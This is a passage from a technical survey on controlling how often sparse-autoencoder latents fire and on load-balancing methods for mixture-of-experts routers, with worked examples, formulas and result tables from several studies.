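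The result depended on the averaging method. When every latent counted equally, there was no clear pattern, and the JumpReLU variants did slightly worse than the other two designs. With latents weighted by firing frequency, the new penalty tended to beat standard JumpReLU, although Gated SAEs had the best scores at low L0.

The equal-weight average describes a latent picked at random from the dictionary, where most latents are rarely active. The frequency-weighted average describes a latent picked from those active on a random token, which is closer to what a researcher sees when reading a text with its latents displayed.

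Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deliberately useless dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, whose activation vectors have 3,584 numbers. In this dictionary, 3,584 latents fire on every token and reconstruct the vectors completely, while the other 127,488 each detect one pair of adjacent tokens. If the pair detectors score 1 and the dense latents score 0, the equal-weight average is 0.97. But at most one pair detector fires on each token, alongside all 3,584 dense latents, so the weighted average is below 0.0003.

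A small dense group also affects the weighted average in more ordinary dictionaries. If L0 is 100 and fifty latents each fire on 40 percent of tokens, those fifty make up 0.04 percent of the dictionary but receive 20 percent of the weight in the average.

For almost all SAEs, the frequency-weighted score fell as L0 rose, but with the new penalty it began to rise again at high L0, which the researchers could not explain. Within each SAE, latents that fired more often were generally harder to explain, although some frequent latents remained interpretable under the new penalty.

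### Ceilings split features and quotas cause false firings

A limit on how often a latent fires does not change how often a feature occurs in the text. Suppose a feature is present on 40 percent of tokens and no latent may fire on more than 5 percent. The dictionary needs at least eight latents to cover the feature, and eight are enough only if no two fire on the same token. Even if each of the eight fires only when the feature is present, it fires on at most an eighth of those tokens.

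An exact quota has the opposite effect on rare features: it forces their latents to fire on tokens where the feature is absent. Suppose a feature occurs on 0.01 percent of tokens and its latent must fire on exactly 0.1 percent. In a million tokens, the feature occurs 100 times and the latent fires 1,000 times, so at least 900 of those firings, or 90 percent, are false positives.

| Constraint on each latent | Feature on 40% of tokens | Feature on 0.01% of tokens |
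|---|---|---|
| None, only a fixed L0 | One latent can cover it | One latent can cover it |
| At most 5% of tokens | At least 8 latents | One latent can cover it |
| Exactly 0.1% of tokens | At least 400 latents | At least 90% of firings are false |

The quadratic penalty encourages the same kind of splitting, though it sets no hard ceiling. With f₀ at 10 percent, the penalty is 2.0λ for one latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens, 1.2λ for two that each fire on 20 percent, and 0.6λ for eight that each fire on 5 percent. An L0 penalty is 0.4λ in all three cases.

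Latents that all read the same direction cannot fire on separate tokens, because each fires whenever the feature exceeds that latent's threshold. To separate the tokens, the latents need encoder rows that also respond to something else, such as topic or language. A latent for position in the document might then split into "late in a document about law" and "late in a document of code". These descriptions may be accurate and easy to write even if the model itself uses a single position feature.

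Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may only divide a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. They are also unsure whether dense latents should be removed, since some may represent meaningful directions. A better loss might need to distinguish those from the pathological ones. They had not tested the SAEs on tasks such as steering or probing.

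A reader of the post raised the same objection. Dense latents could be basis directions of a subspace that is always in use. If so, splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model's features while improving interpretability scores. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter in itself. The researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible, and that they had shared the penalty as an idea to build on. They defended using an improvised training loss as long as the evaluation measures what matters. The reader accepted that principle but doubted that autointerp scores measure what matters.

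The weighted score rules out one version of the objection, that the average rises only because one latent was split into several. If one latent with a score of 0.2 became eight latents with the same score and the same total frequency, the weighted average would stay at 0.2. A higher average therefore requires latents that are easier to explain, but they could still be arbitrary slices of one feature. This risk is real because there is evidence that some dense latents have functions.

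### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a form of the penalty in its next public collection of SAEs, which covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two terms. The main one is proportional to (L0 − L0*)²/L0*, where L0* is the intended number of active latents. Unlike an ordinary L0 penalty, it also pushes L0 up when too few latents are active. The other penalises only high-frequency latents.

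With an aggressive setting of the second term, no latent fired on more than 10 percent of a sample of about 51 million tokens. Even without the highest-frequency latents, frequent latents on Gemma 3 1B were still slightly less interpretable than rare ones.

The paper does not compare these SAEs with otherwise identical ones trained without the frequency term, so it cannot show what happened to the dense features. Any feature that Gemma 3 represents on 40 percent of tokens must be split across several latents or left partly in the reconstruction error. The absence of dense latents in Gemma Scope 2 therefore reflects the training loss and is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense features.

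The collection also includes skip-transcoders, which predict the output of a feed-forward block from its input and add a learned linear map alongside the latents. McDougall and colleagues found that this map improved reconstruction at a given L0. The map can carry dense information, such as content present on every token, without using any latents, but that content then has no dictionary entry to inspect.

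### Quotas that follow a Zipf curve

Feature Choice SAEs control frequency with quotas, by giving each latent a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens in the batch. To choose the quotas, Ayonrinde ranked the latents in public TopK SAEs by frequency and found that they roughly followed Zipf's law, in which frequency is inversely related to rank. The quota for the latent of rank i is

mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

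For SAEs on GPT-2-sized activations, α was about 1.0 and β was about 6.8. The curve explained 98 percent of the variance overall and 99.6 percent between ranks 100 and 20,000. English word frequencies follow a similar curve, with α at 1 and β at 2.7.

Quotas that followed this curve recovered over 10 percent more of the language model's performance than uniform quotas. Ayonrinde takes this as further evidence that features differ in how common they are. The result counts against equal quotas, but it does not establish that the curve describes the model's features. The curve was fitted to the latents of other SAEs, which may already have split or merged features. Even in an untrained SAE, the frequencies follow the curve up to about rank 3,000, compared with 24,000 after training.

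With the settings in these experiments, a Zipf curve can also set quotas far from the features' actual frequencies. There are 24,576 latents, of which 0.8 percent are active on an average token, so a uniform quota is 0.8 percent of tokens for every latent. The Zipf curve gives the last latent about 0.1 percent. This is much better for rare features, but if a feature occurs on 0.01 percent of tokens, at least 90 percent of its latent's activations would still be false. The curve would also give the first 17 or so latents quotas larger than the number of tokens in the batch, so the algorithm has to cap them.

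Chance variation in how often a feature occurs adds more errors. In a batch of 1,536 tokens, a feature that occurs on 0.1 percent of tokens is absent about a fifth of the time, but the quota still forces its latent to fire. Ayonrinde suggests replacing quotas with fixed thresholds when the SAE processes single tokens after training. A latent could then stay inactive, but the quotas would already have shaped its direction.

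Ayonrinde reports no dead latents in Feature Choice SAEs, even with 34 million latents. The Feature Choice rule almost guarantees this as long as batches are large enough to give every latent a token regularly, so the result is not evidence that the latents represent anything.

### Training latents before they die

Ayonrinde first trained the SAEs with Mutual Choice, which selects the highest scores anywhere in the batch, and added two related auxiliary losses, AuxK and aux_zipf_loss. Only an optional final phase used quotas, and it dropped both auxiliary losses.

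The new loss targets latents that still fire, but too rarely to learn much. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the least active quarter and fires less than 60 percent as often as the Zipf curve predicts for its rank. Like AuxK, the loss trains these latents to reconstruct the leftover error. It can train a latent before it dies, or continue training one that AuxK has just revived.

The drawback is that a latent may fire rarely because its feature is rare. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, the curve predicts that the latent at rank 20,000 fires on about 0.12 percent of tokens, so the cut-off there is about 0.07 percent. If a latent at that rank perfectly detected a feature present on 0.01 percent of tokens, it would count as dying. The loss would then train it on errors from tokens where its feature is absent. Ayonrinde did not test whether this damages good latents for rare features.

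### Adjusting biases towards a target

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control frequency through each latent's bias, which the ordinary gradient no longer trains. They divide the latents into ten equal groups with target frequencies from 10 percent down to 0.1 percent, each about 60 percent of the one before. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm compares each latent's recent frequency with two limits:

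- If the latent fires more often than its group's target, the algorithm lowers its bias by a small fraction of its largest recent pre-activation.
- If it fires on fewer than one in a million tokens, the algorithm raises its bias by a small fraction of the group's average largest pre-activation.
- Between these limits, the bias stays the same.

The targets are thus ceilings, so a latent for a feature that appears on 0.01 percent of tokens can fire exactly that often in any group. An exact quota would force some latents to fire falsely. The ceilings alone would allow about 1,600 of the 66,000 latents to be active per token. The resulting SAE had a similar sparsity to a TopK SAE with 300 active latents and reconstructed about as well, so most of its latents must fire well below their ceilings.

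A feature that is active on 40 percent of tokens exceeds even the highest target. The algorithm would keep lowering the bias of its latent until the latent stopped firing, so Chen and colleagues do not let any bias go below −1. In practice, several latents stayed above the 10 percent target. This limit reduces the pressure to split very common features, but the rule includes no test for which latents should be exempt.

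They tested the method on the outputs of feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using text from GitHub and Wikipedia. At equal sparsity, it reconstructed about as well as TopK and better than an L1 penalty. In every experiment, it also beat a version with one target for all latents. Together with Ayonrinde's result for quotas, this is good evidence that a single target frequency is a poor choice. Lowering the highest target from 10 to 5 percent made reconstruction worse, which suggests that frequent latents help reconstruct these activations.

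It is less clear whether the latents are more faithful to the model. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method with one group recovers the true features when the data consist of sparse, non-negative combinations of them and meet several further conditions. Qwen's true features are unknown, so there they checked how many latents reappeared with different random seeds. Their method did better than TopK, but L1 did better still in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the 0.3 percent (about 200) or 0.05 percent (about 33) of latents with the strongest or most selective activations.

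### Dictionaries divided among experts

Another approach balances groups of latents. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels et al., 2024) divides a dictionary into smaller SAEs, called experts, and trains a router to send each activation vector to one of them. Only the chosen expert runs its encoder, to save computation. The paper adds the balancing loss from Switch Transformers to even out the experts' loads. Within each expert, an ordinary TopK rule selects the latents, and nothing balances how often each one fires.

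Switch SAEs can have more latents than TopK SAEs for the same computation per token, so they reconstructed GPT-2 activations better at equal computation. They did worse when both had the same number of latents. Mudide and colleagues suspected that experts were learning copies of the same features. No latent in the TopK SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another's, but 5 to 10 percent of latents in the Switch SAEs did. This share was larger with more experts and smaller at higher L0.

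Mudide and colleagues point out that some copying is unavoidable, because features from different groups will sometimes occur together however the features are divided. For example, suppose there are 16 equally loaded experts and a feature occurs on 40 percent of tokens, spread evenly over all topics. Each token goes to only one expert, so every expert needs its own latent for the feature. Each copy fires on 40 percent of its expert's tokens but only 2.5 percent of all tokens. The histogram for the whole dictionary then shows no dense latent, although the dictionary contains 16 copies of the dense feature.

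With equal loads, each expert handles only 6.25 percent of tokens, so this feature would need at least seven copies even if the router sent its tokens to as few experts as possible. The balancing loss can therefore force duplication that a less constrained router could avoid. Mudide and colleagues varied the strength of the loss from 0.001 to 100 and found that reconstruction was not very sensitive to it, but they did not report how the number of copies changed.

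These copies are easier to deal with than the slices a frequency penalty may produce, because they have nearly the same direction and a researcher can find and merge them. But they also affect interpretability tests. In Switch SAEs with as many latents as the TopK baseline, explanations were better at identifying text on which a latent fires but worse at rejecting text on which it does not. Mudide and colleagues attribute this to duplicated frequent features, which may be easier to detect but also more likely to produce false positives.

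Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, try to reduce duplication by activating two or more experts per token and selecting the top k latents across all of them. They also amplify the difference between each encoder row and its expert's average row by a learned amount. They report 99 percent less redundancy than in earlier SAEs of this kind and 24 percent lower reconstruction error. On 1,500 past-tense verbs, a few experts in their model handled most of the activity, whereas a version with one active expert spread it evenly.

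Activating more experts per token does not by itself remove the need for copies of common features. In Xu and colleagues' SAE, which has 64 experts and activates two per token, each expert is active on an average of 3.1 percent of tokens, the same as in a Switch SAE with 32 experts and one active. With perfectly equal loads, a feature on 40 percent of tokens would need at least 13 copies in either SAE. They keep the same balancing loss, so their improvement probably comes from less common features, uneven loads or the change to the encoder.

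The comparison with ordinary SAEs is also less favourable than it looks. To equalise computation, Xu and colleagues gave the TopK baseline only 768 latents, as many as GPT-2's activation vectors have dimensions, while their own SAE had 24,576. The Switch SAE they trained still failed to beat this baseline, although Mudide and colleagues, using much larger experts, had found that Switch SAEs were clearly better at equal computation.

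If the language model under study is itself an MoE, the SAE can use the model's router instead of its own. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) gives each of the model's experts a separate dictionary of 512 latents, which is active only when the router selects that expert. Four latents fire in each active dictionary. This method needs less arithmetic than searching one large dictionary, but the current implementation is not faster. How often each dictionary is used depends on its expert's load, which in turn depends on how the model's designers balanced the router.

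## How routers keep experts balanced

Without a balancing constraint, an MoE router tends to send most of the tokens to a few experts, which engineers call routing collapse. Shazeer and colleagues observed that this reinforces itself, because the favoured experts train faster and the router then chooses them even more often.

### How an early lead grows

Suppose two experts start out equally good, but the router happens to score expert 1 slightly higher on most tokens. Expert 1 then receives most of the gradients and soon predicts better than expert 2 on almost all tokens, which now justifies its higher scores.

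Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trace this loop in the gradients. Each expert i has one row rᵢ in the router matrix, and its score on a token with activation vector x is rᵢ · x. When the token goes to expert i, the gradients for rᵢ and for the expert's input weights are both multiples of x. If a higher score would reduce the loss, training adds some of x to rᵢ, so similar tokens score higher next time, and the expert learns to process them. This can produce useful specialists, but activation vectors usually have a nonzero mean, so adding x to rᵢ can also raise the expert's score on unrelated tokens.

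An expert gets no gradient from a token that the router does not send to it. Its row of router weights also gets none if the softmax covers only the selected experts. In Switch Transformers, the softmax covers all experts, so every row gets some gradient. This gradient does not indicate whether an unselected expert would have done better, because the layer never computed that expert's output.

### Idle experts and dead latents

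An idle expert resembles a latent that never reaches the top k. Neither learns from tokens for which it isn't selected, and both can be shut out before training starts. The mean activation vector shifts each expert's score by the same amount on every token, just as it shifts a latent's pre-activation. If the vectors differ little between tokens, the router selects the same experts for every token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick make this argument about untrained routers in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*.

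Experts differ from latents in how much they can learn once they are being selected. A latent contributes one fixed direction, so once it has learned that direction, the rest of the error is left for other latents. An expert is a whole network that can keep improving on any token, and nothing in its design stops it from taking over other experts' work. An expert also has no equivalent of a permanently negative pre-activation, because the router always selects the k highest-scoring experts, however low their scores are.

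The remedies for dead latents and idle experts also differ. AuxK can train a dead latent on the reconstruction error because an SAE has a known target, the activation vector. An MoE layer has no target output of its own, only the model's prediction loss many layers later, so designers get idle experts working again by sending them tokens.

### Noise and two losses

The router in Shazeer et al. (2017) adds random noise to each expert's score before it selects the top k experts. It also learns how much noise to add for each expert and token. Because of the noise, an expert that scores slightly below the top k is sometimes selected and trained.

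The noise also makes the load differentiable. Let hᵢ be expert i's score without noise, τ the k-th highest score among the other experts and σᵢ the standard deviation of the noise. The probability that expert i is selected is

Φ((hᵢ − τ)/σᵢ)

An expert one standard deviation below the cut-off has a 16 percent chance of being selected. Adding up these probabilities over a batch gives a smooth estimate of how many tokens each expert receives. The load loss is the squared coefficient of variation (CV) of these estimates, multiplied by a weight.

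A second loss does the same for importance, the sum of the router weights an expert receives in a batch. Shazeer and colleagues used both because one expert may get a few tokens with large weights while another gets many tokens with small ones. In their tests, each loss mainly evened out the quantity it measured.

| Weight of importance loss | Weight of load loss | CV of importance | CV of load | Busiest expert, relative to average |
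|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.07 |

Perplexity was almost the same in all four runs, so stronger balancing did not visibly harm performance here. The balancing losses take time to work, so the router's weights start at zero. At first, noise alone determines which experts are selected, which keeps any expert from running out of memory.

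### The gradient of the Switch loss

The Switch loss, αN Σ fᵢPᵢ, needs no noise because it treats the loads fᵢ as constants and trains only the average probabilities Pᵢ. Its effect on a single token follows from the softmax. If hⱼ is the token's score for expert j, also called its logit, then

∂pᵢ/∂hⱼ = pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) if i = j, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise

In a batch of T tokens, each token contributes 1/T of every average Pᵢ. The gradient on its logit is therefore

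∂loss/∂hⱼ = (αN/T) pⱼ (fⱼ − Σ fᵢpᵢ)

The sum Σ fᵢpᵢ is the average load of the experts, weighted by this token's probabilities. Gradient descent lowers the token's score for every expert whose load is above this average and raises it for those below it.

If four experts have loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the router assigns them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for a token, the average load weighted by those probabilities is 0.34.

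| Expert | Load fⱼ | Probability pⱼ | pⱼ(fⱼ − 0.34) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.144 | Lowers it |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.096 | Raises it |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.024 | Raises it |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.024 | Raises it |

This formula depends on a token's content only through its probabilities, so two tokens with the same probabilities get the same push away from expert 1, even if that expert is right for one and wrong for the other. Only the prediction loss depends on whether the expert is right for the token.

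The push is weaker on tokens for which the router gives one expert a probability close to 1. With a probability of 0.97 for expert 1 and 0.01 for each of the others, the first entry falls from 0.144 to about 0.017. The push disappears when all loads are equal, because every bracket is zero. In practice, loads vary from batch to batch, so some push remains.

The gradient of a router row is the gradient of its logit multiplied by x, so every token can change every row, including those of experts that never process it. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this makes the rows more alike, since all of them absorb the average activation vector. They trained two models, each with 1 billion parameters and 64 routed experts. The average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 in the model trained with the Switch loss and 0.13 to 0.32 in the one trained with the bias method described below,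 depending on the layer.

The gradient formula casts doubt on part of this explanation. For each token, the pushes on the different experts add up to zero, as they do in the table, so under plain gradient descent the Switch loss cannot move all rows in the same direction. The loss could still make the rows more alike by shrinking their differences. With optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step, the pushes also no longer cancel exactly.

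The first model also had a router z-loss, but the second did not. This loss is the squared logarithm of Σ exp(hᵢ), and it keeps the scores small enough for stable arithmetic. Its gradient on hⱼ is 2pⱼ log Σ exp(hᵢ), which has the same sign for every expert. The z-loss can therefore push all the rows in a shared direction, so the experiment does not show how much of the similarity comes from balancing.

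### Limits on where tokens can go

A capacity limit directly caps each expert's load. A capacity factor of 2, which *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes as common, leaves at least half of all slots empty.

How a system handles tokens above the limit affects collapse. Dropped tokens train no expert, so the idle experts stay idle. Some systems instead send these tokens to the next-best expert with free slots, which trains other experts. Dropless routing removes the limit by using matrix operations that handle groups of unequal size. In *Slicing and Dicing*, it gave a small but consistent improvement, except at the highest expert counts, where dropping tokens did about as well. Dropless routing doesn't balance the load, so it still needs another mechanism for that.

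Another option is to divide the experts into groups, one per chip, and have every token use the same number of experts from each group. This balances the chips exactly, although experts within a group can still have uneven loads. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, point out that this restriction also rules out many combinations of experts. With 64 experts and 8 active per token, there are about 4.4 billion combinations. If the experts form eight groups and each token uses one from each, fewer than 17 million remain.

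Expert Choice guarantees equal loads, but for text generation it has the drawback that a token's experts depend on later tokens. An early token can lose its place with an expert because a later one scored higher, and this reveals something about the later token. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculate how much information can leak. If each token uses K experts on average, which is a fraction R of the total, one layer can leak more than

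K log₂((1 − R)/R)

bits per token. With 16 experts and K = 2, this is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying the next token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits. A model could learn to exploit this leak during training and then predict worse when it generates text, because the later tokens do not exist yet.

### A bias that only changes selection

Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed a method that adds no balancing loss and does not look at later tokens. It gives each expert a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. If sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, the layer selects the k experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. But it weights their outputs by sᵢ alone. After each batch, the algorithm lowers the biases of experts with more tokens than average and raises the biases of those with fewer:

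bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of i)

They recommend a step u of 0.001. In their tests, 0.0001 balanced the load too slowly and 0.01 made it fluctuate late in training.

Loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.25, so the first update sets the bias of expert 1 to −0.001 and the other three to +0.001. A token that scores 0.600 for expert 1 and 0.599 for expert 2 now has biased scores of 0.599 and 0.600, so with k = 1 it moves to expert 2. The layer multiplies expert 2's output by the original score, 0.599. A token with scores of 0.60 and 0.55 stays with expert 1, and would need 26 such updates to move.

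Each update can therefore move only tokens that are nearly tied between two experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) proves this for fixed scores. A token switches only if the gap between its biased scores is below 2u, and it always moves to a less loaded expert. The paper also proves that once an expert's load comes within N − 1 tokens of the target, it stays there, but this result requires u to be smaller than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' score gaps. With hundreds of thousands of tokens per batch, that smallest difference is probably far below 0.001.

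Like the Switch loss, the bias does not depend on a token's content, because it is the same for every token. It adds no gradient of its own, but it does affect learning, because the token that moved to expert 2 now trains that expert instead of expert 1.

The sign rule also ignores the size of the imbalance. In the example, expert 1 is three times as far from the average as each of the others, yet every bias moves by the same amount. Wang, Gao and colleagues tried steps proportional to the imbalance, which balanced the load slightly better but did not improve perplexity. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the sign rule failed to keep a brain-imaging model balanced. Its replacement rule makes each step proportional to the relative error in the expert's load, subtracts the average bias and caps the biases. For the four loads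 above and a rate of 0.001, the steps would be −0.0018 for expert 1 and +0.0006 for each of the others.

### Comparing the loss with the bias

Several studies have compared the two methods, with conflicting results. Wang, Gao and colleagues measured balance by the maximal violation, or MaxVio:

MaxVio = (highest load − average load) / average load

For the four loads above, it is 1.8. The bias method reduced it from 0.72 to 0.04 in their models with 1 billion parameters and from 0.52 to 0.04 in those with 3 billion. When Han and Zhong tuned both methods for the best predictions, the loss gave slightly better balance. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) compared scores on seven tasks.

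| Study | Total parameters | Measure | Balancing loss | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | 1 billion | Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | 3 billion | Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Han and Zhong | 1 billion | Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.690 | 3.654 |
| Teng and colleagues | 746 million | Average task score (higher is better) | 54.0 | 50.8 |
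| Teng and colleagues | 10.3 billion | Average task score (higher is better) | 66.3 | 64.3 |

*Slicing and Dicing* covers far more configurations, with over 2,000 training runs and up to 1,024 experts per layer. It tests loss weights of 0.01 and 0.0001, each with and without a bias step of 0.001. No combination was clearly best with up to 128 experts. According to the main text, the 0.0001 weight without a bias was worst, probably because it balances too little. According to a figure caption, all settings performed alike except the 0.01 weight with a bias. Either way, balancing mattered much less than the number and size of the experts.

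As experts were added, the bias began to harm predictions. The ratio of the highest load to the average also rose sharply, although the method is meant to lower it. Li, Rothermel and colleagues suspect that the fixed step becomes too coarse. Softmax probabilities sum to 1 across all experts, so the average falls from about 0.016 with 64 experts to 0.001 with 1,024. A single step is then as large as the average probability and can reorder many experts at once.

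This problem may occur only with that particular step and scoring function. Wang, Gao and colleagues mainly used a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately, so scores need not shrink as the number of experts grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) also reports that the bias method balances loads quickly and keeps them balanced once its constants are tuned. The evidence therefore supports tuning u for each design, but does not show that either method is better in general.

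### Equal counts can hide unequal influence

MaxVio measures only the busiest expert's load relative to the average. If half of 64 experts are idle and the rest get twice the average load, MaxVio is 1. It is also 1 if a single expert gets twice the average and the other 63 share the rest equally. The CV is 1 in the first case but about 0.13 in the second.

Neither measure captures differences in how much weight the router gives each expert's output, either. Suppose half of all tokens go to experts A and C, and the other half to B and D. The router gives A and B a weight of 0.9 each, and C and D a weight of 0.1 each. Every expert has a load of 0.25, so MaxVio is zero. But A and B each receive 45 percent of the total weight, while C and D each receive 5 percent.

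Li, Jin and colleagues address this with a mass-based MaxVio, which applies the same formula to the summed weights instead of the token counts. In the example it is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.8. It measures the same quantity as the 2017 importance loss. The Switch loss does not target that quantity directly.

They developed it in a study of the z-loss, using models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer. Li notes that the z-loss controls the size of the scores, not how often the router uses each expert. Engineers still often treat it as a balancing tool. A large z-loss coefficient caused severe expert collapse in the last layer but happened to help the first layers, where the problem is instead that the router barely distinguishes between experts. Such experts can receive equal loads and still do much the same work. If they also get equal weights, both versions of MaxVio are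 zero, so Li, Jin and colleagues also track the gap between the highest and lowest scores among a token's selected experts. A small gap means the router has little preference.

The bias method can widen the gap between how often an expert is selected and how much it influences the output, because it may select an expert with a very low score and then weight its output by that score. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Kimi-K3, an open model that uses such a bias. In some layers, the bias overrode the router's first choice on more than 70 percent of tokens, and it occasionally promoted experts that the router had ranked below 400th.

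A whole layer of experts can become useless even when its load looks balanced. Jin and colleagues saw this in models with 60 and 180 billion parameters and 768 routed experts per layer, trained with the bias method. In the lower layers, the experts' weights shrank to a tenth of their initial size or less. Switching off all the routed experts in such a layer barely changed the model's quality, because the layer still had a shared expert that processes every token. Mass-based MaxVio might not detect this either, because it compares experts within a layer and all of these were weak.

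Part of the cause is the optimiser, AdamW, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. The gradients in these layers were so small that the constant dominated this sum and the steps became tiny, while weight decay kept shrinking the weights. Reducing the constant kept the experts' weights large but did not bring a matching improvement in task performance.

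Routing equal numbers of tokens to the experts in the first MoE layer had not been enough to make them useful. A better remedy was to give that layer its own next-token prediction loss early in training, so that later layers could not substitute for it. In the 180-billion-parameter model, using this loss for the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps prevented the collapse, improved the load balance and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.8 points. Jin and colleagues also found collapsed layers in the released models Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8-Max and MiMo-v2.5-pro.

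### What open models use

Recent open models use both approaches, often together. DeepSeek-V3 combined the bias method with a weak balancing loss, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same combination for models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. A bias can balance a whole batch even when the router sends most of one long document's tokens to a few experts. The loss applies within each sequence and prevents extreme cases of this.

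DeepSeek-V4 also uses hash routing in its first few layers. A fixed function of the token's identity determines its experts, so there is no learned router that could collapse. Loads can still be unequal, because a very common token always goes to the same experts.

Kimi-K3 also has a balancing bias, while Qwen3-235B-A22B balances load over the global batch, which combines the tokens from all chips in a training step. The older open models Mixtral and OLMoE use the Switch loss with a z-loss.

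## How balancing changes which tokens an expert receives

Every balancing constraint evens out the experts' loads over some set of tokens. That set may be one document, the few documents that a single chip processes at once, or all the tokens in a training step. The set's size and variety affect what the experts can specialize in.

### The same specialists in two batches

Take a layer with two experts and k = 1, trained on equal amounts of code and prose. The router sends all code to expert 1 and all prose to expert 2, each with a probability of 1. In a batch that is half code and half prose, both experts have a load of 0.5 and an average probability of 0.5. Leaving out its weight α, the Switch loss is

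2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1

which is the value for even routing. In a batch of code alone, expert 1 gets everything, and the loss is

2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2

which is the highest possible value. A batch of prose alone also gives 2. The router treats every token the same way in all three batches, but the loss accepts its division of labour only in the mixed one.

The balancing gradient on single tokens also differs between the two batches. If the router gives the matching expert a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, the mixed batch still has equal loads, so the gradient is zero. In the code batch, the gradient on each token's score for expert 1 is proportional to 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09, so training lowers that score on every code token, even though expert 1 is the code specialist.

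A short calculation shows what balancing within small batches adds. When the average probabilities match the loads, the loss averaged over several batches of equal size is

N Σ f̄ᵢ² + N Σ Var(fᵢ)

where f̄ᵢ is the load of expert i over all batches together and Var(fᵢ) is the variance of its load between batches. The left-hand term is the loss for the combined batches. The right-hand term penalises an expert for being busier in some batches than in others. For the code and prose specialists, each term equals 1. If every batch comes from a single domain, the right-hand term is a penalty on specializing by domain.

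Experts can still divide the tokens within each batch. One expert might take punctuation and the other might take words, in both code and prose, without unbalancing the load.

### Balancing over the whole batch

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that most open-source training software computed the loss within a micro-batch, the part of a training batch that one group of chips processes at a time. For a large model, a micro-batch holds only a few sequences. Engineers also tend to fill it with text from one domain, so it often resembles the batch of code.

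Their remedy needs little communication because the groups of chips exchange only one number per expert. The groups add up their token counts to get the global loads f̄ᵢ, and each group then computes N Σ f̄ᵢPᵢ with its own average probabilities Pᵢ. The loss is linear in Pᵢ, so the average over the groups equals the loss for the whole batch. If there are too few chips to process the batch in one pass, a buffer accumulates the counts from successive passes.

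Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on sequences of 4,096 tokens, with narrow and wide balancing. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 | 15.3 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 | 48.1 |
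| 15 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 | 42.1 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.3 | 46.3 |

Perplexity fell steadily as the balancing scope grew from 2 to 512 sequences, with most of the drop by 128. Widening the scope from 2 to 8 sequences helped the smallest model more than using six experts per token instead of four, which takes 50 percent more expert computation.

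With narrow balancing, most experts were selected equally often on English literature. A few were selected slightly more often on code and mathematics, but none had a selection frequency above 0.15. With wide balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. General, legal and literary texts in Chinese shared many of their most frequently selected experts, and these hardly overlapped with those selected most often for code.

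These controlled training runs are causal evidence that balancing over a narrow scope suppresses specialization by domain and makes predictions worse. Widening the scope changed both specialization and prediction quality, so the runs do not establish that predictions improved because the experts specialized. Selection frequencies show only which tokens reach an expert, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate specialization more rigorously.

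### Variety, strength and timing

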